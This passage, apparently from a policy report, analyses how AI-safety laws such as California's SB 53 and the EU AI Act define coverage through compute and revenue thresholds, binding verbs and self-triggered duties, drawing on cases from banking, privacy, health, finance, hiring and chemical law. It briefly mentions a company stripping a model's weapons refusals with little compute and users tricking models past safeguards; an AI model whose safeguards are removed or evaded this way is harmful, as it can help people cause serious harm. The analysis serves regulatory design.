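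A compute threshold could produce the same dispute. A developer might train several models on one cluster of chips, keep a single log of the total, and claim that no model crossed 10^26 operations. The law should therefore require records for each model from the start of training, and specify what officials may assume if a developer hasn't kept them.

### Staying below a threshold

A company can also accept the method of counting and keep its size below the threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, imposed extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and heavier ones above $50 billion. In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018), Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson compared how banks near a threshold changed after the act with how other banks changed over the same period,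 to separate the law's effect from the wider economy's. They found that banks just below a threshold slowed their growth.

This is lawful avoidance, and it may serve the law's purpose, since a smaller bank can do less damage when it fails. But a developer that stops training at 9.5×10^25 operations may not have made its model safer. If better data or algorithms make up for the missing compute, the model is just as dangerous and the duty no longer applies.

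### Adding up training compute

Developers train models in stages. They start with a long run on a large body of data, then fine-tune the model on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. SB 53 counts the initial run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Suppose a company called Alder uses 8×10^25 operations for initial training and 3×10^25 for further training. California's SB 53 counts both stages, so Alder's total of 1.1×10^26 is above the law's threshold of 10^26 and Alder is covered. If the law counted only the initial run, Alder would be 20% below the threshold.

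The date coverage starts is less clear. According to *SB 53* (2025), a September bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the definition covers a person who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. If Alder plans both stages from the beginning, it is covered once training starts, but if it decides on the second stage a year later, it is covered only from then. Alder's planning documents will be the main evidence of its intent.

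Alder could also divide the work by training three specialised versions of its 8×10^25 model, for coding, biology and general conversation, with 1.5×10^25 operations each. Alder would have used 1.25×10^26 operations in total, but only 9.5×10^25 would have gone into each finished model. Whether Alder is covered depends on whether these count as three models or one, a question much like the one about Apple's browsers. Apple's purpose test might not help the state here, since a coding model and a biology model do have different purposes.

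Now suppose Alder stops at 8×10^25 operations and another company, Birch, adds the remaining 3×10^25. The finished model is the same as in the first example, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person" has used, so on a literal reading nobody is covered. Two subsidiaries of one parent could try the same arrangement, because the definition mentions affiliates for revenue but not for compute. A court might well reject their argument, especially as SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally, but a drafter could prevent it by adding "and affiliates".

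In another case, Alder trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations and Birch adds 10^23 more. SB 53 covers only Alder, because Birch's own compute is a thousandth of the threshold. If the law counted the model's total compute instead, Birch would also be a frontier developer, although it contributed less than 0.1% of that total.

The EU uses a lower figure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

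| Case | Finished model | Covered by SB 53's compute test | Covered by the EU's systemic-risk rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder trains with 8×10^25, then 3×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Alder | Alder |
| Alder makes three versions, adding 1.5×10^25 to each | 9.5×10^25 each | Nobody, if they are separate models | Alder |
| Alder trains with 8×10^25, Birch adds 3×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Nobody, on a literal reading | Both, since a third of Alder's compute is about 2.7×10^25 |
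| Alder trains with 1.2×10^26, Birch adds 10^23 | About 1.2×10^26 | Alder | Alder, since a third of its compute is 4×10^25 |

The EU test closes the gap between Alder and Birch in the third case. Oddly, though, the more compute went into the original model, the more a modifier can add before it becomes responsible. Neither law covers Birch in the last case, even if Birch used its 10^23 operations to remove the model's refusals to help with weapons.

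There is good reason to exclude most such companies. Many businesses adapt large models for ordinary uses, and a law based only on the model's total compute would require each of them to do the work of a frontier laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues suggest separate obligations for the original developer and for those who modify its models. A narrow duty on anyone who knowingly removes safeguards would address the worst case without measuring compute.

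### Distilled models and compute after training

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute. If Alder distils its 1.2×10^26-operation model into one that takes 5×10^24 operations to train, the student's training compute is a twentieth of California's threshold. Counting the teacher's training would put the total above the threshold, but SB 53 doesn't mention teachers. Alder remains a frontier developer because of the teacher, but the duty to publish a report with each new model applies only to frontier models, and SB 53 encourages but does not require incident reports about other models.

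New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed in June 2025, which expressly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The EU counts compute spent on generating synthetic data. That would include the compute the frontier model uses to produce training data for the distilled model, but not necessarily the compute used to train the frontier model itself. Counting all of the frontier model's compute would cover too much, since a tiny model trained on a few thousand chatbot answers would then exceed the threshold.

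Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A model below the threshold may then perform as well as one above it, but a law that counts only training compute will not cover it. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The model generates huge numbers of attempted answers, which looks like ordinary use, but the developer then trains it on the results. A developer that left the compute for generating those answers out of its total would have a weak argument under the EU's wording, which includes activities intended to improve the model before release. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which of its operations count.

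### Revenue and affiliates

California's revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot escape it by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But whether a company is an affiliate depends on what counts as control, the same question that British companies exploited with their orphan subsidiaries. A technology company that owns 49% of a laboratory and supplies all its computers may not count as an affiliate.

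The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the heavier duties can reach a fast-growing developer late. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 avoids them until January 2028, by which time it may have released several models. But the delay also means that every company knows on 1 January whether the duties apply to it. Developers are also less likely to stay below this threshold deliberately than below a compute threshold, because few would turn customers away to keep revenue under $500 million.

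Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size for this reason. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an influential model while still small, and which a size threshold could have missed. A size threshold can also cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this second problem because a company must meet its compute threshold as well as its revenue threshold.

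### How SB 53's scope changed before it passed

In early July 2025, all of SB 53's duties applied to any developer that had used more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small startups. By September the revenue threshold was $500 million, and the bill no longer applied to foundation models below the compute threshold. The committee's September analysis lists both changes among those legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

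Some of the changes broadened the bill. The July proposal would have exempted a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue entirely, whereas the final version gives it the lighter duties. Legislators also lowered the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The most important loss may be the power to update the definition. Under the July bill, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation on or before 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Attorney General would have had to consider international standards and public comments, and to aim for a simple test that outsiders could verify and developers could apply before training. Covering smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, would have required new legislation. If such developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney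 General could only have reported to the legislature with a proposal.

Legislators removed this power. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass a bill to adopt them. This protects developers from an official who might stretch the law to reach an unpopular company, but it also gives them another chance to lobby whenever the number needs changing. A fixed threshold gradually becomes wrong in both directions, because more companies cross 10^26 as chips get cheaper, while better methods produce dangerous models below it. The July bill's conditions seem a reasonable answer to the worry about overreach, and developers would apparently have lost only the chance to block an update.

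The EU gave its regulator more discretion. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and can also consider other evidence, such as a model's test results or its number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold.

### Covering whole companies, or designating them

Some of these problems disappear if coverage depends on the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with triggers such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Alder would then gain nothing by dividing its work into three models or distilling a large one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to assess whole companies. Risk also comes from computer security, management decisions and models that a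 company uses internally but never releases, so a check on one model can miss much of it.

A spending threshold has its own accounting problems, because a company could book research as product development or pay a partner to do it. It would also miss a small laboratory that finds a cheap way to build a powerful model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition would include such a laboratory and would never need updating. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether it was covered, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

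Official designation deals with that uncertainty. An agency names the company, and the duties start after a set period, which is six months under the Digital Markets Act. The act's numerical thresholds create only a presumption that a company is covered. A company can rebut it, as Apple did for its advertising and maps services, according to the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026). The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, as it did in April 2024 for the iPad's operating system, even though Apple had successfully argued that this was a separate service.

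How much evidence it should take to rebut a presumption is still in dispute. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has argued before the EU's highest court that raising doubts should be enough. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that in October 2026 an adviser to the court recommended a stricter test, a "high degree of plausibility". The court has not yet ruled and need not follow the advice.

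Designation takes staff and invites lawsuits. Nearly three years passed between Apple's designation and the judgment on its app stores, although Apple had to comply from March 2024. Designation can also come late if it depends on the number of users. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, almost four years after its release. For AI safety, an agency would need to act on evidence about a model's abilities, ideally before release.

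A drafter could combine a compute threshold with a power to designate. This is a made-up example:

> A person is covered if it trains a model, or adds to a model's training, and the total compute that anyone has used to train the model by then exceeds 10^26 operations. A person is exempt if it and its affiliates together supplied less than a tenth of that total. The agency may designate any other developer whose model has similar capabilities, and the designation takes effect after 90 days.

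This covers Birch when it adds 3×10^25 operations to Alder's 8×10^25, but not when it adds 10^23 to a finished frontier model. Alder isn't covered just because an unrelated developer later extends its work. Distilled models and the three specialised versions aren't covered until the agency acts, and the meaning of "similar capabilities" is open to dispute. But each developer knows whether it is covered on the day it starts training, and it gets 90 days' notice if that changes. Ninety days is a long time when a dangerous model is already in use, so the agency might also need a power to shorten the notice period in an emergency.

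## Choosing the verb and the level of effort

Once a developer knows that a law covers it, the verb determines whether it has to act. Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" determine how much it has to do.

### May, should, shall and must

In the sentence "A developer ___ publish its test results", "may" lets the developer choose. "Should" only recommends publishing, so a developer that keeps its results private usually breaks no law. "Must" requires the developer to publish. "Shall" normally does too, but people also use it for predictions, and drafters use it in sentences that impose no duty, such as "this act shall take effect in January".

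For this reason, the US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* tells officials to write "must" instead of "shall", and notes that the federal courts made the same change in their rules of procedure. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Plain Language Principles* also advises against using "will" for requirements.

"Must" isn't perfectly clear either. ARMA Magazine's *Antiquated Policy Wording* (2021) points out that policy writers also use it to set conditions of eligibility. In "An exempt developer must have fewer than 50 employees", "must" sets a condition for exemption rather than a duty to limit staff. "A developer is exempt if it has fewer than 50 employees" avoids the ambiguity.

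Another solution is to define the verbs. OASIS, which publishes technical standards, uses a definition in which "MUST" and "SHALL" both mean an absolute requirement, but only when written in capitals. California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main duties, defines "shall" as mandatory and "may" as permissive. Changing every "shall" in SB 53 to "must" would therefore achieve little.

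### When "shall arrest" did not guarantee an arrest

"Shall" can still fail to bind if the rest of the provision leaves a choice. In June 1999, Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters from outside her home in Castle Rock, Colorado, in breach of a restraining order. According to her complaint, she contacted the police repeatedly from 7.30 that evening until almost one in the morning, and they did nothing to enforce the order. He murdered the girls, then arrived at the police station at about 3.20 and opened fire, and officers shot him dead.

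Under Colorado law, an officer "shall use every reasonable means" to enforce a restraining order. The officer "shall arrest" a person who violates it, or seek a warrant if an arrest would be impractical. Gonzales sued the town, arguing that the law gave her a right to enforcement that the Constitution protected as property.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by seven votes to two in *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Gonzales* (2005). The majority did not believe that Colorado had made enforcement mandatory. American police have long used their own judgement about arrests, even under statutes that seem to forbid it, so the majority wanted a stronger sign than "shall" that the legislature meant to end that discretion. It also objected that Gonzales had not specified whether the police owed her an arrest, an application for a warrant, or some other reasonable step. Justice Scalia wrote,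 "Such indeterminacy is not the hallmark of a duty that is mandatory." The majority added that even a mandatory duty would not necessarily have given her a personal right to enforcement.

According to The New York Times, the two dissenters replied that states had passed these laws precisely to end police discretion, because officers were not enforcing the orders.

The decision gives companies little help in arguing that their own duties are optional, because it relied on a tradition of police discretion. It matters more for the duties that AI laws place on officials. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. If the office failed to review developers' reports, a person later injured by a faulty model would struggle to show that "shall" gave them a personal right to that review.

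Writing "must" might not have helped Gonzales. Training guidelines for another mandatory-arrest law told officers "You have no discretion" and "You must arrest". Police still debated what the law meant after the Castle Rock decision, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Mandatory Arrest Statutes*. A drafter can do more by naming one required act, setting a deadline for it and stating who can go to court if it isn't done.

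### California's dispute over browser signals

Some browsers can automatically send every website a signal asking it not to sell or share the user's personal information. The best-known signal is Global Privacy Control. In November 2020, California voters approved a privacy law that covers such signals, and businesses and the state soon disagreed about whether websites had to obey them.

The disputed text is in *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.135*, where subdivision (a) requires a business to post links such as "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". Subdivision (b) excuses the business from posting them if it lets people opt out through a signal. The section then states, "for the purposes of clarity", that a business "may elect" which of the two subdivisions to comply with. But subdivision (e) lets a consumer authorize someone else to opt out for them, including through a signal, and the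 business "shall comply" with that opt-out whichever subdivision it has elected.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) argued that a business could post the links and ignore the signals, because the word "if" in subdivision (b) seemed to make signals an alternative to links. It also objected that no signal could yet reach every website, platform and app, and that nobody had settled what a business should do when two signals conflicted. Advertising groups complained that the proposed rules would make businesses "guess which signals comply", according to MediaPost's *Ad Groups Say Proposed California Privacy Regulations Conflict With Law*.

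The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes the detailed rules, replied that a business has to honour the signal whether or not it posts the links. If it posts them, it may respond to a signal with a pop-up asking the user to reconsider. To leave the links out, it must process the signal without pop-ups, fees or changes to how the site works, which the agency calls "frictionless" processing.

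The CPPA (2022) supported this by noting that subdivision (b) cited the agency's power to make rules on frictionless processing, not its separate power to make rules on signals in general. Both sides also claimed support from the negotiations over the law. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix A* (2023), its reply to public comments, quotes a commenter who said of the measure, "We wrote it this way", and insisted that there was "no optionality" about responding to signals.

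The agency's reading fits subdivision (e) better, since that subdivision is hard to reconcile with a right to ignore signals. But it gives "may elect" an unusual meaning, because most readers would think that a business choosing between (a) and (b) was choosing between links and signals. MediaPost's *ANA Urges California Privacy Agency To Revamp Proposed Rules* noted that the law's provisions appeared contradictory. A business that read the law in 2021 as making it optional to honor signals could therefore fairly claim to have acted in good faith.

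That claim is much weaker now because the agency's rules (CPPA, 2026) require a business that sells or shares personal information to process any valid signal. They also state that the statute does not let a business choose between posting links and honouring signals.

Enforcement began before the new law took full effect, because earlier rules already required businesses to honour such signals. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, partly for ignoring Global Privacy Control. Because Sephora settled, the court did not have to decide a disputed point of interpretation. In September 2025 the agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, $1.35 million for privacy failings that included ignoring the signals.

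A firm that interprets an opt-out narrowly can face enforcement, just as a firm that ignores one can. PlayOn, a school-sports media and ticketing company, accepted opt-out requests by phone and email but did not apply them to the tracking technologies on its websites, according to *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights* (Burstein, Hutnik and Donahue, 2026). The agency took action against the company in March 2026.

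The agency also had trouble choosing its own verb. Its first draft said a business "should display" whether it had processed a signal, although the agency's explanation called this a requirement. The final rules of 2023 weakened "should" to "may". The word has been "must" since 1 January 2026, as Mondaq's *Show Me That You've Opted Me Out* reports, so users can now expect every covered site to confirm that it has processed their signal.

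A later California law, AB 566, requires browser makers, from 1 January 2027, to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The Box Commons' *Preliminary Comment on CPPA Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026) predicts that signals will spread from people who seek out privacy tools to all Californian internet users, though users will still have to turn the setting on. AB 566 leaves the words "may elect" in the older section.

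### "Addressable" security measures in health care

American hospitals, insurers and their contractors must protect electronic patient records under the Security Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2003 under the health privacy law HIPAA. The rule labels some of its detailed security measures "required" and others, including encryption, "addressable".

An organization must assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate for it. If so, it must adopt the measure. If not, it must record why, and adopt an equivalent measure where one would be reasonable and appropriate. There was a good case for this flexibility, because the same rule covers a two-doctor clinic and a national hospital chain, and encryption was expensive and awkward in 2003.

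The department has long maintained that "addressable" does not mean "optional". But when it proposed new rules in January 2025, it was concerned that some organizations were treating addressable measures as optional. A manager who sees some measures labeled "required" and others "addressable" will naturally assume that the second group matters less. An organization can also write a short memo explaining why encryption is unreasonable, and regulators may never read it unless there is a breach.

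A rule's verb and object also caused trouble in a case against MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas. The hospital lost a laptop and two USB drives holding unencrypted data on about 35,000 people, and the Department of Health and Human Services fined it $4.3 million. A federal appeals court threw out the fine in 2021. The rule required hospitals to "implement a mechanism" for encryption, but it did not require the mechanism to protect every device. The court held that MD Anderson had implemented one because it had an encryption policy and gave staff the tools to follow it.

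The 2025 proposal would end the distinction by making all the measures mandatory, with specific exceptions. Organizations would have to encrypt patient data in storage and in transit, and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department estimated that the changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year, and hospital groups objected strongly. The proposal had not become law by the end of 2025, when the department's published agenda listed May 2026 as the target for a final rule. The 2003 wording remains binding until that rule replaces it.

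### From "reasonable" to "sufficient" steps

A duty can also specify how hard a firm must try. The EU's first Markets in Financial Instruments Directive required investment firms to take "all reasonable steps" to get clients the best possible result when carrying out their orders, considering price, cost, speed and other factors. Its successor, MiFID II, changed this to "all sufficient steps" from January 2018.

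A broker required to take "reasonable" steps can defend itself by showing that it acted as a sensible broker would, even if its clients kept getting poor prices. Steps are "sufficient" only if they are enough to achieve a result, so the change to "sufficient", read literally, might make a single bad trade a breach.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, rejected that extreme reading. It said in its guidance that "sufficient" set a higher standard than "reasonable", but that firms did not have to get the best result on every order. They had to keep checking that their arrangements worked and correct any deficiencies.

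It is hard to tell how much the new word improved clients' results. MiFID II also introduced detailed public reports on the quality of trading, along with many other changes to the markets, so a change in prices after 2018 can't be attributed to the new word alone. The EU suspended the reports from trading venues in 2021, partly because investors rarely read them.

"Sufficient" would be harder to apply to catastrophic AI risk. A broker carries out thousands of orders, and a regulator can compare the prices it got with those available elsewhere. A developer might go ten years without a catastrophe because its safeguards were sufficient or because it was lucky. A law that required "all sufficient steps" to prevent model theft would therefore need to specify a test, such as resisting a team of professional hackers for a month.

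### The verbs of SB 53

SB 53 uses "shall" for almost all its duties, but what follows the verb varies greatly.

Some of the duties require a definite act. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Officials can check most of these duties by looking at the developer's website, the relevant dates or its files.

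Other duties require only a description. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including applying safeguards and reviewing whether they are adequate before release. The list does not require the safeguards to be adequate. A developer could comply by describing a process in which executives consider the evidence and decide case by case. Similarly, the report that accompanies a new model must summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a large developer can comply by reporting that none were.

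The act limits how little a developer can write. The California Legislature defined a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document stating that the developer does none of these things would probably not qualify. Duties to describe also have the advantage of letting outsiders compare companies' methods without forcing every company to use the same one. The legislature was open about this choice. In its findings, it wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the act imposes a general duty of care.

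Qualifiers weaken some of the remaining duties. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may not have to change anything after a review. It must also give employees who work on these risks a "reasonable internal process" for raising concerns anonymously. The act leaves the developer less room to decide what is "reasonable" by setting some minimum requirements: the employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and officers normally see the disclosures every quarter.

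SB 53 also contains provisions that are openly optional. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in what they disclose. This wording achieves little by itself, but it is clearly not a requirement.

### The verbs of the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice mostly uses "will", as in "Signatories will". The Fish and Wildlife Service would object to that verb, but it suits a voluntary code because each sentence is a promise by the companies that sign. The AI Act itself uses the binding "shall".

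Signatories to the code promise more action than SB 53 requires. They promise to run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the code's glossary places above best practice. They also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early. SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties.

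But the code relies heavily on "appropriate", including for safety mitigations. The glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This resembles "sufficient" in MiFID II, because both focus on whether a measure works rather than how hard the company tried. The code also requires mitigations to be robust under adversarial pressure, such as users' attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. However, they only need to be "sufficiently" robust, so a signatory and the AI Office could still disagree about how many successful attacks are too many.

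### Firmer wording and what it costs

The firmer versions below are made up.

| Weak clause | Cheapest defensible reading | Firmer wording | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53: describe how the developer "approaches" applying safeguards | Describe a case-by-case process with no minimum | "Must not release a model until its safeguards pass the tests in the framework" | Delays some harmless releases; rewards developers for choosing easy tests |
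| SB 53: update the framework "as appropriate" | Review it and change nothing | "Must publish each year an updated framework or its reasons for changing nothing" | More paperwork, some of it boilerplate |
| SB 53: a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous concerns | An online form that goes to the project's own managers | "Must appoint a recipient who does not answer to the managers of the model concerned" | Staff time |
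| EU code: "appropriate" safety mitigations | Whatever the company can argue is suitable and necessary | "Must withstand the attack tests that the AI Office lists and updates" | The AI Office needs experts; tests go out of date |
| California privacy law: "may elect" | Post the links and ignore the signals | "Must honour every valid signal, and may omit the links if it does so without pop-ups" | Every covered website has to detect signals |
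| Health Security Rule: "addressable" encryption | Write a memo explaining why encryption is unreasonable | "Must encrypt all patient data, except in the cases listed here" | Replacing old equipment, including at small clinics |

The change to the yearly update would put very little burden on developers, and it would create a public record of what each one knew when it decided to change nothing. Requiring developers to pass tests before release is a much bigger step because it would turn a disclosure law into one that can block a product. The legislature would also have to decide whether to let developers choose the tests.

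## Avoiding triggers that the regulated firm controls

When a firm's own finding triggers a legal duty, such as a developer "confirming" an incident, the firm can delay the duty by delaying the finding. The finding may be that a product is dangerous or that the law covers the firm. The firm doesn't have to lie, because a company that never tests its product can honestly say it knows of no danger. This kind of trigger also puts careful firms at a disadvantage, because if two companies sell the same product, only the one that looks for problems takes on the duty.

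### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores résumés. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in results by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Many people would think that a score that recruiters look at every day substantially assists them.

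The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define the phrase. It proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it in December, and changed it again after a second hearing in January, as CIO Dive reported. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) illustrates the only three situations in which the final rule covers a tool. The tool must be the only factor in a decision, carry more weight than any other factor, or overrule people, for example by removing candidates whom recruiters had already picked for interview. The September draft also covered a tool used to "modify" a conclusion drawn from other factors, but the department dropped that word in December. A tool may therefore not be covered if its score only nudges a recruiter towards a different choice.

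Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by combining three scores. The software's score counts for 34%, and the recruiter's and the manager's for 33% each. The law applies because the software's score has the most weight. If the employer cuts the software's share to 32% and raises the other two to 34%, the law no longer applies, although almost the same people will get interviews. The employer could also keep the original weights and describe the recruiter's and manager's scores as a single factor, "human review", worth 66%. Its decisions would stay the same, but it could then argue that the law doesn't apply.

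Whether a score "carries the most weight" depends on weights that only the employer knows and that it can change at any time. There was still a case for a narrower definition, because this wording is more definite than "substantially" and a broad definition could have required a yearly audit from every employer whose recruiters glance at a score.

### Why a missing notice proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

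The study does not conclude that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have sent their notices by email. Others may have used it and decided it fell outside the definition, or paid for an audit and kept the results private. An outsider finds no notice in any of these cases. The study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but can't work out what share of employers don't. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

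Employers had reasons besides the cost of an audit to decide they were exempt. Local Law 144 doesn't ban biased software, but an audit that showed large differences between groups could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Auditors said in interviews for a companion study some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. The published audits reported 386 ratios comparing how different groups fared, and only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators begin to suspect discrimination. Employers with bad results may have kept them private, though *Null Compliance* can't prove this.

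Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools, even without enforcement. One company in the Cornell study did not use its software for New York jobs. Avoiding the law in this way is legal and removes the risk that the city was worried about.

The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Applicants usually learn that an employer uses a tool from the notice, so an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt and gives no notice also makes complaints less likely. The State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department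 had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

Better wording would not have fixed the hotline, so the definition was only part of the problem. But it made the department's job harder, because inspectors have to find out how each employer makes decisions before they know whether the law covers that employer. After the audit, the department agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

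### When the regulator has to make the finding

A trigger can also fail when a regulator controls it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate industrial chemicals but did not generally require companies to test them. To order tests, EPA had to find that existing data were inadequate. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies produced a lot of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. The first option required some evidence of harm before EPA could order the tests that would supply that evidence. The second did not require evidence of harm, but EPA often lacked data on exposure too.

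In 1988 a federal appeals court made it easier for EPA to order tests by ruling that the agency needed only a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting a risk. But EPA still had to issue a formal rule each time, which could take between two and ten years, according to a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2005 it had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of them. Companies had also volunteered data on more than 2,000 widely used chemicals, so the number of orders understates what EPA knew.

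The same act contained a trigger that companies controlled. A company had to tell EPA if it obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical posed a substantial risk. A company that ran no tests was less likely to obtain such information.

Restricting a chemical required even more evidence. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. Manufacturers challenged the ban, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of it. The act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. EPA had compared a ban with no further regulation, but had not worked out the costs and benefits of intermediate options, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. The court also found that EPA had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes.

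The court had reasons beyond the wording, since EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of at least $128 million. But the court's reading meant that EPA had to analyse a series of milder measures before it could ban any substance, even one as well studied as asbestos. EPA restricted no other existing chemical under this power for more than two decades afterwards. The GAO counted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals that EPA had ever restricted under the act, and Congress had ordered the restrictions on one of them, the industrial compounds known as PCBs.

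Congress rewrote the act in 2016. EPA can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding a risk, though it must explain the need in writing. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. It also required EPA to start evaluating ten chemicals within six months, and set deadlines for finishing each evaluation and for regulating any unreasonable risk.

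Before the reform, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA had not acted within 90 days of being told about it. Now EPA must make a finding about the chemical's risk before production can begin.

EPA found unreasonable risks from all of the first ten chemicals. By the end of 2024 it had issued final rules on five of them, as many as it had restricted in the act's first 40 years. One rule banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, 45 years after EPA began work on asbestos. Companies challenged several of the rules in court. The GAO reported in 2023 that EPA had missed most of its deadlines and that reviews of new chemicals usually took longer than 90 days, which delays harmless products too. Even so, campaigners were able to use the deadlines to sue EPA when it was late.

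### Self-exemption under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its own system is not high-risk even though it is meant for a listed use. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm and must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
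- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) warns that firms might place a person between an AI system and its final decision and then argue that the act doesn't apply. This human "veneer", as the paper calls it, may do little to reduce the danger, because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. The paper also notes that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed laws that would cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Such laws would give employers an argument much like the one about weights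 in New York.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject part of this tactic. Under the draft, a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", though a person's role can help show that the system's task really is preparatory. If a provider splits a system into parts that together influence an important decision, the draft still treats them as one system.

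A provider that claims the exemption must also register its system in the EU's database. In 2025 the Commission proposed removing this requirement. EU data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the requirement but shortened the registration form (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

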